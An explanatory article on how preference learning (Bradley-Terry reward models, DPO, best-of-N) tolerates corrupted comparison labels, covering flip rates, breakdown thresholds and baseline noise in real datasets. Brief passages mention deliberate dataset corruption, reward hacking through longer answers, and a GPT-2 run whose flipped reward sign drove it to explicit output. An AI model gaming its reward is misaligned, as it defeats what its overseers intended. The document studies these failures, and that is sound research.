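# How much label corruption preference learning can withstand

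## What is learned from preferences, and what counts as breakdown

Preference learning trains a machine-learning model on comparisons. Someone marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and from many thousands of these marks the model learns which kinds of answer to produce. Developers of language models use it after the initial training on text, partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a very good one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought the method into deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long, and a few hundred to a few thousand choices per task were enough for most tasks.

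Some preference labels are wrong because annotators misread, get tired, disagree with one another or are swayed by a confident tone. Occasionally, someone corrupts a dataset on purpose. How many wrong labels a trained model can tolerate depends heavily on what counts as a wrong label and what counts as a failed model, so both need exact definitions.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as the better. To learn from such pairs, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. It gives every answer a single number, its reward r, and makes the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B the logistic function of the difference:

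P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the judge picks A 73 percent of the time. A gap of 3 raises that to 95 percent, and equal rewards lower it to 50 percent. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives an older, equivalent form, in which each answer has a strength e^r and its chance of being picked is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

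A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with an extra output layer, that estimates r. Training adjusts it to minimise the average over all preference pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(marked better) − r(marked worse))

When the label is right, the difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. At a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the label is right and 1.31 if it is wrong. The strength of the push on the model's scores equals one minus the probability that the model gives to the label. At a margin of 1, this strength is 0.27 for a right label and 0.73 for a wrong one. At a margin of 3, the figures are 0.05 and 0.95, so a wrong label on such an easy pair pushes about twenty times as hard as a right one. For this reason, some losses (redescending losses) let the influence of such a label fall back to zero. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) notes that Bradley-Terry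 training nevertheless remains common.

### From a reward model to a policy

The policy is the model that produces the answers. The usual training objective rewards it for high scores and charges it for moving away from its starting point, the reference policy:

maximise: average r − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same. The constant β sets how strongly divergence from the reference policy is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the known solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the trained policy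 gives the better answer 73 percent of the time, at a divergence of 0.11. Halving β raises the share to 88 percent and the divergence to 0.33. If the reward model swaps the two rewards, the trained policy at β = 1 gives the worse answer 73 percent of the time, so it performs worse than the reference policy.

Best-of-N draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, with no further training. With N = 4 and a reward model that orders answers correctly, the kept answer beats a fresh draw 80 percent of the time. A reward model whose scores are pure noise gives 50 percent, and one that reverses the order gives 20 percent. Researchers usually express the amount of selection as a divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for N = 4. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is only an upper bound. In one of its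 examples, the true divergence levels off at 0.69 however large N grows, with a win rate of 75 percent.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution above around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: r equals β · log(policy / reference), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels in any comparison. Putting this into the reward-model loss gives

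loss = −log σ(β · [log-ratio of the answer marked better − log-ratio of the answer marked worse])

where an answer's log-ratio is the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. Suppose β = 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved that of the worse. The margin is then log 2, about 0.69, the policy predicts the label with probability two thirds, and the loss is 0.41. A wrong label would give 1.10. The weighting of pairs is the same as before, so a wrong label on a pair that the policy orders well pushes hard here too, this time directly on the policy.

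### Flips and random replacement

A flip reverses a label, so the worse answer is marked as the better one. The flip rate ε is the share of preference pairs with flipped labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) add noise this way in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapping the chosen and rejected answers with a fixed probability. Other researchers replace a share ρ of the labels with random ones. When a label has two possible values, half of the random labels are correct, so the flip rate is only ρ/2.

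The flip rate is half the replacement rate, which is easy to miss. Christiano and colleagues' model includes a 10 percent chance that the human answers at random, which is a flip rate of 5 percent. Similarly, a method that withstands 60 percent replacement noise has withstood a flip rate of 30 percent. Even replacing every label at random gives a flip rate of only 50 percent, at which point the labels carry no evidence. Flip rates can rise beyond that to 100 percent, where every label is backwards.

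Results from image classification transfer even less well. Shen and colleagues note that neural networks in that field are known to be robust to label noise, but that the noise there is spread randomly over many classes. If 80 percent of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the correct class still gets 20 percent of the labels and each wrong class gets about 9 percent, so the most common label is the right one. With only two answers to choose from, a model trained on labels that are 80 percent wrong learns to prefer the worse answer.

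A label also counts as flipped only relative to a correct label. Many experiments define the correct label using a large reward model in place of the human judge, and call its score the gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, always marked the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred, so their labels had no errors by construction. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a second version in which they drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model instead, and 33.6 percent of their 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones.

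A third of the labels in that dataset favoured the worse answer, though nobody had deliberately corrupted them. The damage was modest by one measure: the best gold reward that selection could reach still grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, with a slightly looser fit (for the smallest reward model, an R² of 0.951 against 0.992). Errors of this sort fall mostly on pairs with nearly equal rewards, and the Bradley-Terry loss allows for them by design. The same share of errors spread evenly over easy and hard pairs could have a different effect. When people supply the labels, there is no gold reward to check against, and an experimenter's flips add to the baseline noise, meaning the errors already in the data.

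Label corruption falls into three kinds. Random flips affect every pair with the same probability. Pair-dependent errors are more likely on some pairs than others, such as those where the two answers are almost equally good or the worse one is longer. In deliberate corruption, someone chooses which labels to flip to bring about a particular result.

### What breakdown means

Robust statistics, the study of estimates from contaminated data, has had a notion of breakdown since Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971. Donoho and Huber gave it a finite-sample form in 1983, which *Breakdown and Groups* restates. The breakdown point is the smallest share k/n of the n observations that, when changed to arbitrary values, can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean and median of 3. Changing the 5 to 5,000 moves the mean to 1,002 but leaves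 the median at 3. Moving the median arbitrarily far requires changing three of the five numbers. The breakdown point is 1/n for the mean and about one half for the median.

An estimate can be well short of breakdown, as classically defined, and still be poor. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) shows that the median remains bounded as long as more than half of the observations are good, but converges to a wrong value when the contamination lies to one side. If 40 percent of a sample lies above all the good observations, the overall median falls at the 83rd percentile of the good ones. If the good observations are normally distributed, that is almost one standard deviation too high.

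The definition fits rankings even less well. It requires a space in which distances can grow without limit, as *Breakdown and Groups* explicitly states, but two rankings of the same items can be no further apart than a ranking and its reverse. Davies and Gather write in *The Breakdown Point* that extensions beyond estimates of location, scale and regression have met with "more or less success".

*Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (Werner, 2021) explains why the classical breakdown point does not suit models that rank items by a linear score. Multiplying every score by a million leaves the order unchanged, so a huge coefficient does not mean the ranking has failed. With the usual penalty on large coefficients, the estimate stays finite however the data are altered, so classical breakdown never occurs, even when the ranking is ruined. The worst outcome for a ranking is a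 reversal, which is worse than guessing. Werner therefore defines the order-inversal breakdown point as the smallest share of altered data points that can flip the sign of every nonzero coefficient.

In the simplest case, with one predictor and a loss that counts misordered pairs, this breakdown point is 1 − √0.5, or about 29 percent of items. Werner counts altered items, and each one spoils every comparison in which it appears. Ten items make 45 comparisons, for example, and altering two items affects 17 of them, while altering three affects 24, just over half. Altering 29 percent of the items therefore corresponds to corrupting half of the pairs. In preference data the corruption is in the label of a pair, so the figure to compare with the median's breakdown point is one half, not 29 percent.

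Werner also finds that if the loss grows without limit, as the logistic loss does, a small, fixed number of extreme points can force the reversal however large the dataset. That result assumes an adversary who can set inputs and outcomes to any value, not one who can only flip labels. A neural reward model also has no short list of coefficients whose signs one could read. The scale still carries over, with the correct order at the top, guessing in the middle and reversal at the bottom.

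Corruption can change a ranking a little or a lot, so a single number may not be enough to describe breakdown. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) uses a breakdown function, which gives the smallest amount of corruption that can cause a change of each size. The paper applies it to the consensus of many voters' rankings, which is the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs. How much corruption the consensus can tolerate depends on how decided the preferences were to begin with. In one example with four items, shifting less than 5 percent of the votes was enough to reverse more than half of the pairs in the consensus. Where nearly all voters agreed, it took a large shift. Where the votes split between two rankings that differed only in the order of two neighbouring items, a small change took little corruption, but a large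 change still took a lot.

In preference learning, a breakdown threshold is the smallest corruption rate ε at which a chosen performance measure m(ε) is at or below a chosen failure level f. A threshold must also specify the type of corruption. For example, one threshold is the rate of random flips at which pairwise accuracy falls to 50 percent, and another is the corruption rate at which best-of-16 sampling no longer improves on the starting policy. There is no reason to expect these two rates to be the same.

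### Four outcomes that can fail separately

Pairwise accuracy, the standard measure, is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. It depends only on the order of the two scores, so the reward margin, the distance between them, can shrink considerably before accuracy changes. Suppose that judges prefer A to B 90 percent of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2, and that 30 percent of labels are then flipped at random. A now wins 66 percent of the recorded comparisons, and a model that fits them perfectly has a margin of 0.66. The margin has fallen by 70 percent, but accuracy is unchanged because the model still scores A higher. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained reward models. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5, while accuracy held up comparatively well until 30 to 40 percent of the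 labels were flipped.

Whether a thinner margin matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N uses only their order, so a uniform shrinkage doesn't change its choices, but training with a KL penalty also depends on how far apart they are. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers and β = 1, cutting the reward gap from 1 to 0.3 lowers the share of better answers from 73 to 57 percent. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the policy is likely to produce. The minimum time to a given improvement grows as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times longer. Even a reward model with perfect accuracy can train a policy arbitrarily slowly. Rescaling the scores, which is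 common practice, undoes a uniform shrinkage, but it cannot restore differences that have become too small to distinguish from noise in the fit.

The policy's gain over its starting point, measured in gold reward or as a win rate, is therefore a separate outcome. Reward model accuracy predicts it poorly even without added label errors. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.366 between reward models' accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark and the quality of the policies trained with them, although the accuracies all lay between 73 and 76 percent, and a range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher score on the RewardBench benchmark did not reliably give a better policy. In its experiments, a reward model with 7 billion parameters improved results mainly by making answers longer, while one with 72 billion kept lengths stable.

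Gain also depends on the amount of optimisation. In the best-of-N experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The curve rises until d = a/(2b), falls back to zero at d = a/b and is negative beyond that. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models with N up to 405. The plain Bradley-Terry model gave the highest scores to its own selections, but the gold reward model rated those selections lowest. A corruption rate that looks harmless at N = 4 may not be harmless at N = 400, so a threshold for policy gain means little unless the amount of optimisation is also given.

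A model can fail on one narrow kind of prompt with little change in any of these averages. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 preference pairs, 500 of them on a single topic, and the labels on all 500 are flipped. The overall flip rate is 0.5 percent, but the local flip rate, the share of flipped labels among pairs on that topic, is 100 percent. On a test set with the same mix of topics, a model that learned this topic exactly backwards and everything else correctly would lose half a percentage point of accuracy.

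### Thresholds and steep curves

A true threshold is a jump, or a point at which the behaviour changes in kind, though people often use the word for a curve that merely drops fast. Majority voting has jumps. If 60 of 100 voters rank A above B, nine of those 60 can switch sides without changing the result, but eleven switching reverses it. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, describe this with a stability radius for rankings built from such votes. The consensus ranking stays exactly the same as long as the averaged votes move by less than that radius.

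Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and that all of them improved with more data above that threshold. Four passes over the same data did not help, but four times as much data did, so the problem was too few comparisons, not too few training steps. Label flips make each comparison less informative, so a model trained on a small dataset might fall back to near chance at a flip rate where one trained on a large dataset would still perform well above it.

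A steep but continuous decline can look like a jump. If 101 people label the same pair, each with the same independent chance of a flip, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time at a flip rate of 40 percent, 84 percent of the time at 45, half the time at 50 and 16 percent of the time at 55. With 10,001 people, the majority is still right about 98 percent of the time at a flip rate of 49 percent, and nearly all of the decline happens within a couple of percentage points on either side of 50. The decline becomes an actual jump only in the limit of unlimited labels.

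Flip rates of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent are too widely spaced to distinguish the two, since any sharp fall between neighbouring points fits either description. Closer spacing helps, and so does repeating the experiment with more data. If the fall moves towards a flip rate of one half as the dataset grows, its earlier position reflected the sample size rather than a fixed limit on what the method can withstand.

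## Random flips: why one half is the limit

Random flips are the simplest kind of label corruption. If they are independent of one another, we can work out with a few lines of algebra what they destroy, what they leave intact, and how many extra labels would make up for them.

### What flips do to a preference

Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B with probability P. A recorded label favours A in two cases. Either the judge preferred A and the label stayed as it was, which has probability (1 − ε)P, or the judge preferred B and the label flipped, which has probability ε(1 − P). Adding the two gives the observed preference probability:

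P_obs = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P_obs − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

The flips multiply A's lead over an even split, P − 1/2, by 1 − 2ε, the remaining signal. Below a flip rate of one half, this factor is positive, so the answer that most judges prefer still wins most of the recorded comparisons. At one half it is zero, and each label is equally likely to favor either answer, whatever the value of P. Above one half it is negative, and the answer that fewer judges prefer wins most of the comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports results consistent with the one-half case. Its reward models trained on entirely random labels scored 0.532 and 0.452 on two benchmarks where guessing gives 0.5.

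For the earlier example of a 90 percent preference and 30 percent flips, the formula gives an observed probability of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. The Bradley-Terry margin, which equals the log-odds log(P/(1 − P)), falls from 2.20 to 0.66. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that a policy that minimises the DPO loss on flipped data reproduces exactly these observed probabilities. Such a policy therefore keeps the order of the answers but understates how strongly judges prefer one to the other.

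Random flips understate strong preferences more than weak ones. At the same flip rate, a 60 percent preference loses 60 percent of its log-odds (from 0.41 to 0.16), while a 99 percent preference loses 82 percent (from 4.60 to 0.83). However strong the preference, its log-odds after flipping cannot exceed log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Clear and overwhelming preferences therefore end up with similar log-odds, and multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't undo this.

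This also means that the Bradley-Terry model no longer fits exactly. Suppose A beats B 90 percent of the time and B beats C 90 percent of the time. The model then implies that A beats C 98.8 percent of the time, because log-odds add. Flipping 30 percent of the labels at random changes the three log-odds to 0.66, 0.66 and 0.82, although the third should be the sum of the other two. A reward model with one score per answer therefore cannot match all three pairs. If the pairs are equally common, the best fit keeps the order A, B, C but places neighbouring answers about 0.5 apart, compared with 2.2 for clean labels.

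The same algebra applies to a model's error rate. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the relation, which goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988:

share of flipped labels the model disagrees with = ε + (1 − 2ε) · true error

When 40 percent of labels are flipped at random, a model with a true error of 10 percent disagrees with 42 percent of the labels, and a model with a true error of 20 percent disagrees with 44 percent. The better model still disagrees with fewer labels, even if none of the candidates is perfect, but the gap shrinks from ten points to two. If the test labels are flipped at the same rate, a flawless reward model scores only 60 percent.

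A better algorithm cannot move the limit, because flip rates above and below one half can produce identical data. Option A wins 66 percent of the recorded comparisons if it truly wins 90 percent and 30 percent of labels flip, but also if it truly wins 10 percent and 70 percent of labels flip. Choosing the first explanation requires assuming that most labels are right. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which estimates a flip rate from the comparisons themselves, therefore treats the rate as identifiable only below one half. Someone who knew from another source that the rate was 70 percent could reverse every label and reduce it to 30 percent, so the information is lost completely only at exactly one half.

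### The cost in labels

If a label for A counts as +1 and a label for B as −1, the average of n labels has an expected value of (1 − 2ε)(2P − 1) and a random error of at most about 1/√n. Flips shrink the expected value but barely change the random error, so it takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to restore the original ratio between them.

| Flip rate | Remaining signal | Labels needed to replace one clean label |
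|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 |

These multipliers hold for pairs that split judges almost evenly. The multiplier is higher on lopsided pairs, because their clean labels hardly vary and flips add most of the randomness. For P = 0.9 and 30 percent flips, it is about 16, though such pairs need few labels to begin with.

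Choosing among many candidate models costs the same factor. Diochnos proves this for a finite set of candidates, one of which is perfect, and a learner that picks whichever disagrees with the fewest labels. Call a candidate bad if its true error is e or more. On flipped labels, the perfect candidate disagrees with a share ε of them, and a bad one with at least ε + (1 − 2ε)e. The learner avoids all the bad candidates if its sample estimates every disagreement rate to within half of that gap. A standard bound on sampling error turns this into a sufficient number of labels, with H the number of candidates and δ the accepted chance of failure:

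n ≥ 2 · log(2H/δ) / (e² (1 − 2ε)²)

For a million candidates, a target error of 5 percent and a 1 percent chance of failure, this comes to about 24,000 labels at a flip rate of 10 percent and about 382,000 at 40 percent.

A sufficient number could still be wasteful, so the other half of the question is whether a better method could get by with less. A result from privacy research answers it for Bradley-Terry rewards. Annotators who want to keep their opinions private can flip their own labels at an agreed rate before handing them in, a technique known as randomised response. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, study rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. Written in terms of the flip rate, their lower bound on the squared error of any estimator, given enough labels, is of the order of

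(d/n) · (1 + ε²/(1 − 2ε)²)

Near one half this bound grows like 1/(1 − 2ε)², so the extra labels are unavoidable, and the paper constructs an estimator that attains the bound up to a constant. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves that the error of a policy trained with a version of DPO corrected for a known flip rate is at most of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε). To keep that guarantee constant as ε approaches one half, n must again grow like 1/(1 − 2ε)².

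### A straight line or a cliff

The algebra so far shows that accuracy ends at 50 percent when the flip rate is one half, but not how it gets there. If a learner sees one label for each pair and takes it as correct, its accuracy is 1 − ε, which falls in a straight line as the flip rate rises. With the same flips, the accuracy of a majority vote over many independent labels has the late, steep fall described earlier. The table gives the accuracy of majority voting when the correct answer is clear and only flips cause errors.

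| Labels per pair | ε = 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 49% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 55% | 51% | 50% |
| 11 | 99% | 92% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 50% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% | 84% | 58% | 50% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 74% | 50% |

With 101 labels and a flip rate of 40 percent, about 61 labels are right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer labels are right, which is two standard deviations below the average. At a flip rate of 45 percent, the average is about 56, only one standard deviation above that threshold. As the flip rate rises from 49 to 50 percent, accuracy drops by about one percentage point with a single label and by about eight with 101.

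Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, but a reward model trained on them need not follow the straight line, because it uses the same weights to score every pair. Thousands of labels on similar pairs therefore jointly determine how it scores a new one. How flat its curve stays, and how late it falls, depends on how many labels effectively contribute to each judgement. That number depends on how much the pairs have in common in the model's representation of them.

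### Im and Li's theorem

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove this as a theorem for preference optimisation. They consider two kinds of noise. In one, each label flips with probability ε. In the other, they draw each label from a Bradley-Terry model after dividing the true margins by a constant ω, so a larger ω makes all labels closer to random, and close pairs are mislabelled most often. The results are nearly the same for both once they convert ω into an equivalent flip rate.

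The theorem concerns prompts that all have the same two possible answers, each one token long. It assumes that the prompts' embeddings, the vectors the language model uses to represent them internally, form two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere. The first answer is right for prompts in one cluster, and the second is right for prompts in the other. A parameter γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated, and an angle measures how far apart the two centres are.

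The theorem also assumes that training stops early. When DPO training begins, the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is zero and every label has equal weight in the gradient. The first update moves the model along an average of the embeddings, with each one added or subtracted according to its label. Flips shrink this average by a factor of 1 − 2ε, while its sampling error stays at roughly √(log N/N) for N labels. The theorem covers training short enough that the boundary between the two classes stays close to this initial direction.

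Under these assumptions, the error on new prompts is, with high probability, at most c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where d is the dimension of the embeddings and c is a constant, as long as

ε ≤ ½ − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N/N)

The error bound is practically zero for tight clusters in thousands of dimensions, and it doesn't depend on ε. Flips therefore do almost no harm until their rate reaches a threshold just short of one half. This threshold moves closer to one half as the data grow or the clusters tighten. Going from 1,000 labels to 100,000 reduces the square root from 0.083 to 0.011. For loosely clustered data, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), which is the earlier data requirement increased to account for poor separation.

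The theorem gives the shape of the curve, but the factor C, which depends on the angle between the clusters, makes it useless for numerical forecasts. The conditions in the paper's appendix require the cluster centres to be at least 157 degrees apart, and they allow an angle that wide only if log N exceeds 24, which means more than 26 billion labels.

A simpler argument covers flip rates just below one half, and it holds for any number of labels and any separation. Flipping one set of labels produces a model whose predictions are exactly opposite to those of the model produced by flipping all the other labels instead. The expected error at a flip rate ε is therefore one minus the expected error at 1 − ε. It follows that the expected error is one half at a flip rate of one half and that the curve has no curvature there, so accuracy approaches chance along a nearly straight line. The majority-vote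 curves have the same symmetry. The line is steep and follows a long plateau when the data are well separated, and it is shallow and starts early when they are poorly separated.

Im and Li first checked this on artificial data. They drew points in 512 dimensions from two such clusters and trained a linear model for ten passes with each of three losses: DPO, IPO, which uses a squared error, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss that is zero beyond a fixed margin. They varied the concentration from 1/8 to 2, the sample size from 200 to 2,000 and the flip rate from 0 to 50 percent in steps of 2.5 points, with 100 runs for each setting. Under all three losses, accuracy fell slowly at low flip rates and roughly linearly near one half. The slow decline continued to higher flip rates with tighter clusters and with more data.

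They then trained all the weights of the language model Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements that either fit or don't fit a given trait. They chose two traits that differ in how well the model separates fitting from non-fitting statements. The average embeddings of the two groups were 18.3 apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" but only 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". Over ten runs at each flip rate, accuracy on the well-separated trait held up to a higher flip rate and then fell more steeply, while accuracy on the poorly separated trait began to fall linearly at a much lower flip rate.

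Separation depends on the model as well as the data. An instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model had the largest gaps on both traits (7.2 and 19.5) and withstood flips best. A 3-billion-parameter model had the smallest gaps (3.3 and 10.3) and withstood flips least well. Beyond a certain point, widening the gap helped little.

These tests support the pattern more than the proof. The embeddings have an average length of about 140, so a gap of 18 between the cluster centres amounts to an angle of roughly 8 degrees, far below 157. The predicted shape still appears, which suggests that it holds well outside the theorem's conditions. However, the tests cover only two traits and very short answers, and they measure only accuracy at telling the preferred answer from the other. They don't show whether a policy that writes long answers degrades in the same way.

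### Where the premises fail

Voting removes errors only if they are independent. Suppose 101 annotators share a misconception that makes them all wrong on the same 40 percent of pairs. The majority is then right on 60 percent of pairs, and adding a thousand more annotators with the same misconception would not improve its accuracy.

Something like this happened in the work for OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Hired labellers chose the best of four summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers later labelled a sample themselves. Two labellers agreed 46 percent of the time, a labeller and a researcher 38 percent (plus or minus five points), and two researchers 61 percent. The labellers, unlike the researchers, also strongly preferred summaries copied from the source to summaries written by people. The researchers attributed this to labellers coming to rely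 on checking for copying because it is quick. More votes from the same labellers would have reinforced the shortcut.

Flip rates that differ between pairs are less of a problem, provided that labels flip independently and each pair's rate stays below one half, because the majority label on every pair is then still correct. If the rate for one kind of pair is above one half, the majority label on those pairs is wrong, however low the overall rate is.

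The limit of one half also assumes enough data. Real datasets have a fixed size, and flips reduce the information they contain. If flips increase the required data by the same factor for the minimum of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found, a flip rate of 40 percent would raise that minimum to 50,000. The theory of Aouad and colleagues likewise predicts that under noisy labels, the usual growth of reward begins only at a larger number of comparisons.

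Models that are too simple can fail in a more surprising way. Diochnos's result applies to a learner that counts disagreements, while reward models minimise the logistic loss, which can give different results. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates a theorem by Long and Servedio about linear models. For any flip rate between zero and one half, and any loss in a broad convex family that includes the logistic loss, there is a problem that a linear rule solves perfectly on clean data, but where training a linear model to minimise that loss on flipped data gives no useful accuracy.

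A small example shows how this can happen. Let the reward be a·x + b·y for two features x and y, and let there be four equally common kinds of pair. In the first, the better answer exceeds the worse by 1 in x and 0 in y. In the second, the differences are 0.01 and 0.05. In the other two, they are 0.01 and −0.01. A reward that uses only x orders all four correctly. With clean labels, training can keep raising a until even a difference of 0.01 in x produces a large margin. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the loss on the first kind of pair is lowest when its margin, which equals a, is 0.85, so a stays near that value. Training then raises b to reduce the loss on the second kind of pair, and ends up near a = 0.87 and b = 8.9. These weights put the last two kinds in the wrong order, so accuracy is 50 percent at a flip rate of 30 percent, however much data there is.

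*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) gives the general reason. A flipped example far on the wrong side of the boundary has a loss roughly equal to its distance from the boundary, so training can lower the average loss by moving the boundary towards such examples. A model flexible enough to give each kind of pair its own margin can avoid this tradeoff. Large neural networks are much closer to that than a two-feature formula is, which is probably why the failure is rare in practice, although nothing guarantees that it won't occur.

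Flexibility brings the opposite danger, because a large network that passes over the data often enough can memorise every label, including the flipped ones. At a flip rate of 30 percent, the pushes from right and wrong labels on clear-cut pairs balance at a margin of 0.85. Once the model has reached that margin on all of them, it can lower the training loss further only by learning which individual labels are flipped. A learner that judges each new pair by the single most similar training pair relies on one label, so its accuracy is about 1 − ε at best.

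Memorisation also makes flipped labels harder to detect. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* estimates the flip rate on held-out comparisons because a model that has fitted a wrong label predicts that label, so scoring on the training comparisons understates the rate. Im and Li exclude memorisation from their theorem by stopping training early.

### Full reversal

When the flip rate exceeds one half, the symmetry that protects a model at lower rates works against it. If every label flips, the training loss for any scores r equals the loss that clean labels would give for −r. The reward model then learns the true rewards with the wrong sign, as precisely as it would have learned the right ones from clean labels. A policy trained on those scores favours the worst answers that the reference policy is still likely to produce.

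OpenAI once trained such a policy by accident. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was trained towards negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. In terms of the objective from the previous section, it was maximising −r − β · KL.

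The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, even if the tone was happy. With the sign reversed, these continuations became the most strongly preferred in the data. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. OpenAI described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The labels in this case were correct and the error came later, but it affected the policy as if the reward model had been trained on fully flipped pairs. It also shows why flipping every label is worse than flipping half of them at random. When every label is reversed, the policy is consistently trained towards what people dislike, instead of having nothing consistent to pursue. The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggested that labellers should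 have something like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

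## How much error preference data already contain

Researchers usually study label flips by reversing a known share of the labels in an existing preference dataset and reporting results against that share. Some of the labels they leave unchanged are also wrong, so the total share of wrong labels is normally higher than the reported share. The difference depends on the dataset's original error rate, which can only be estimated.

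### How injected flips combine with baseline noise

Let η be the baseline noise and ε the share of labels the experimenter then flips at random. As with a single preference, random flips multiply the correct labels' lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε, so the remaining signals multiply:

1 − 2 · total flip rate = (1 − 2η)(1 − 2ε)

With 25 percent baseline noise and 30 percent injected flips, the product is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the total flip rate is 40 percent. Adding the two rates would overstate the total at 55 percent, because the injected flips correct 30 percent of the labels that were already wrong (7.5 percent of the dataset).

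Baseline noise of 25 percent quadruples the number of labels needed, under the earlier rule, before anyone injects flips. Injecting flips into 30 percent of the labels raises the factor from 4 to 25. The limit is still 50 percent injected flips, which leaves no signal whatever the baseline.

The formula assumes that injected flips hit right and wrong labels at the same rate. Random selection ensures this on average, regardless of how the baseline errors are distributed. If the experimenter instead picks pairs by difficulty, a 25 percent baseline error rate and 30 percent injected flips could give any total from 5 percent, if the flips correct every wrong label, to 55 percent, if they hit only right ones. The total is also an average over pairs. With 30 percent injected flips, the remaining signal is 0.36 where the local baseline error rate is 5 percent, but 0.04 where it is 45 percent.

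### Mistakes, close calls and differences of values

Much of the research on label noise uses HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chatted with an AI assistant and picked one of two replies at each turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the dataset, notes that workers often preferred replies containing links that did not work. These choices were errors because the workers had been told to reward honest replies and would probably have chosen differently had they clicked the links. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI-generated ratings. Fixing the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

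A close call differs from a clear labeling error because either label would be about as good. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give an example from HH-RLHF in which a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Ten reward models gave the pair an average margin of 0.003. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of answers and found more disagreement among those who switched back and forth between the answers at least twice.

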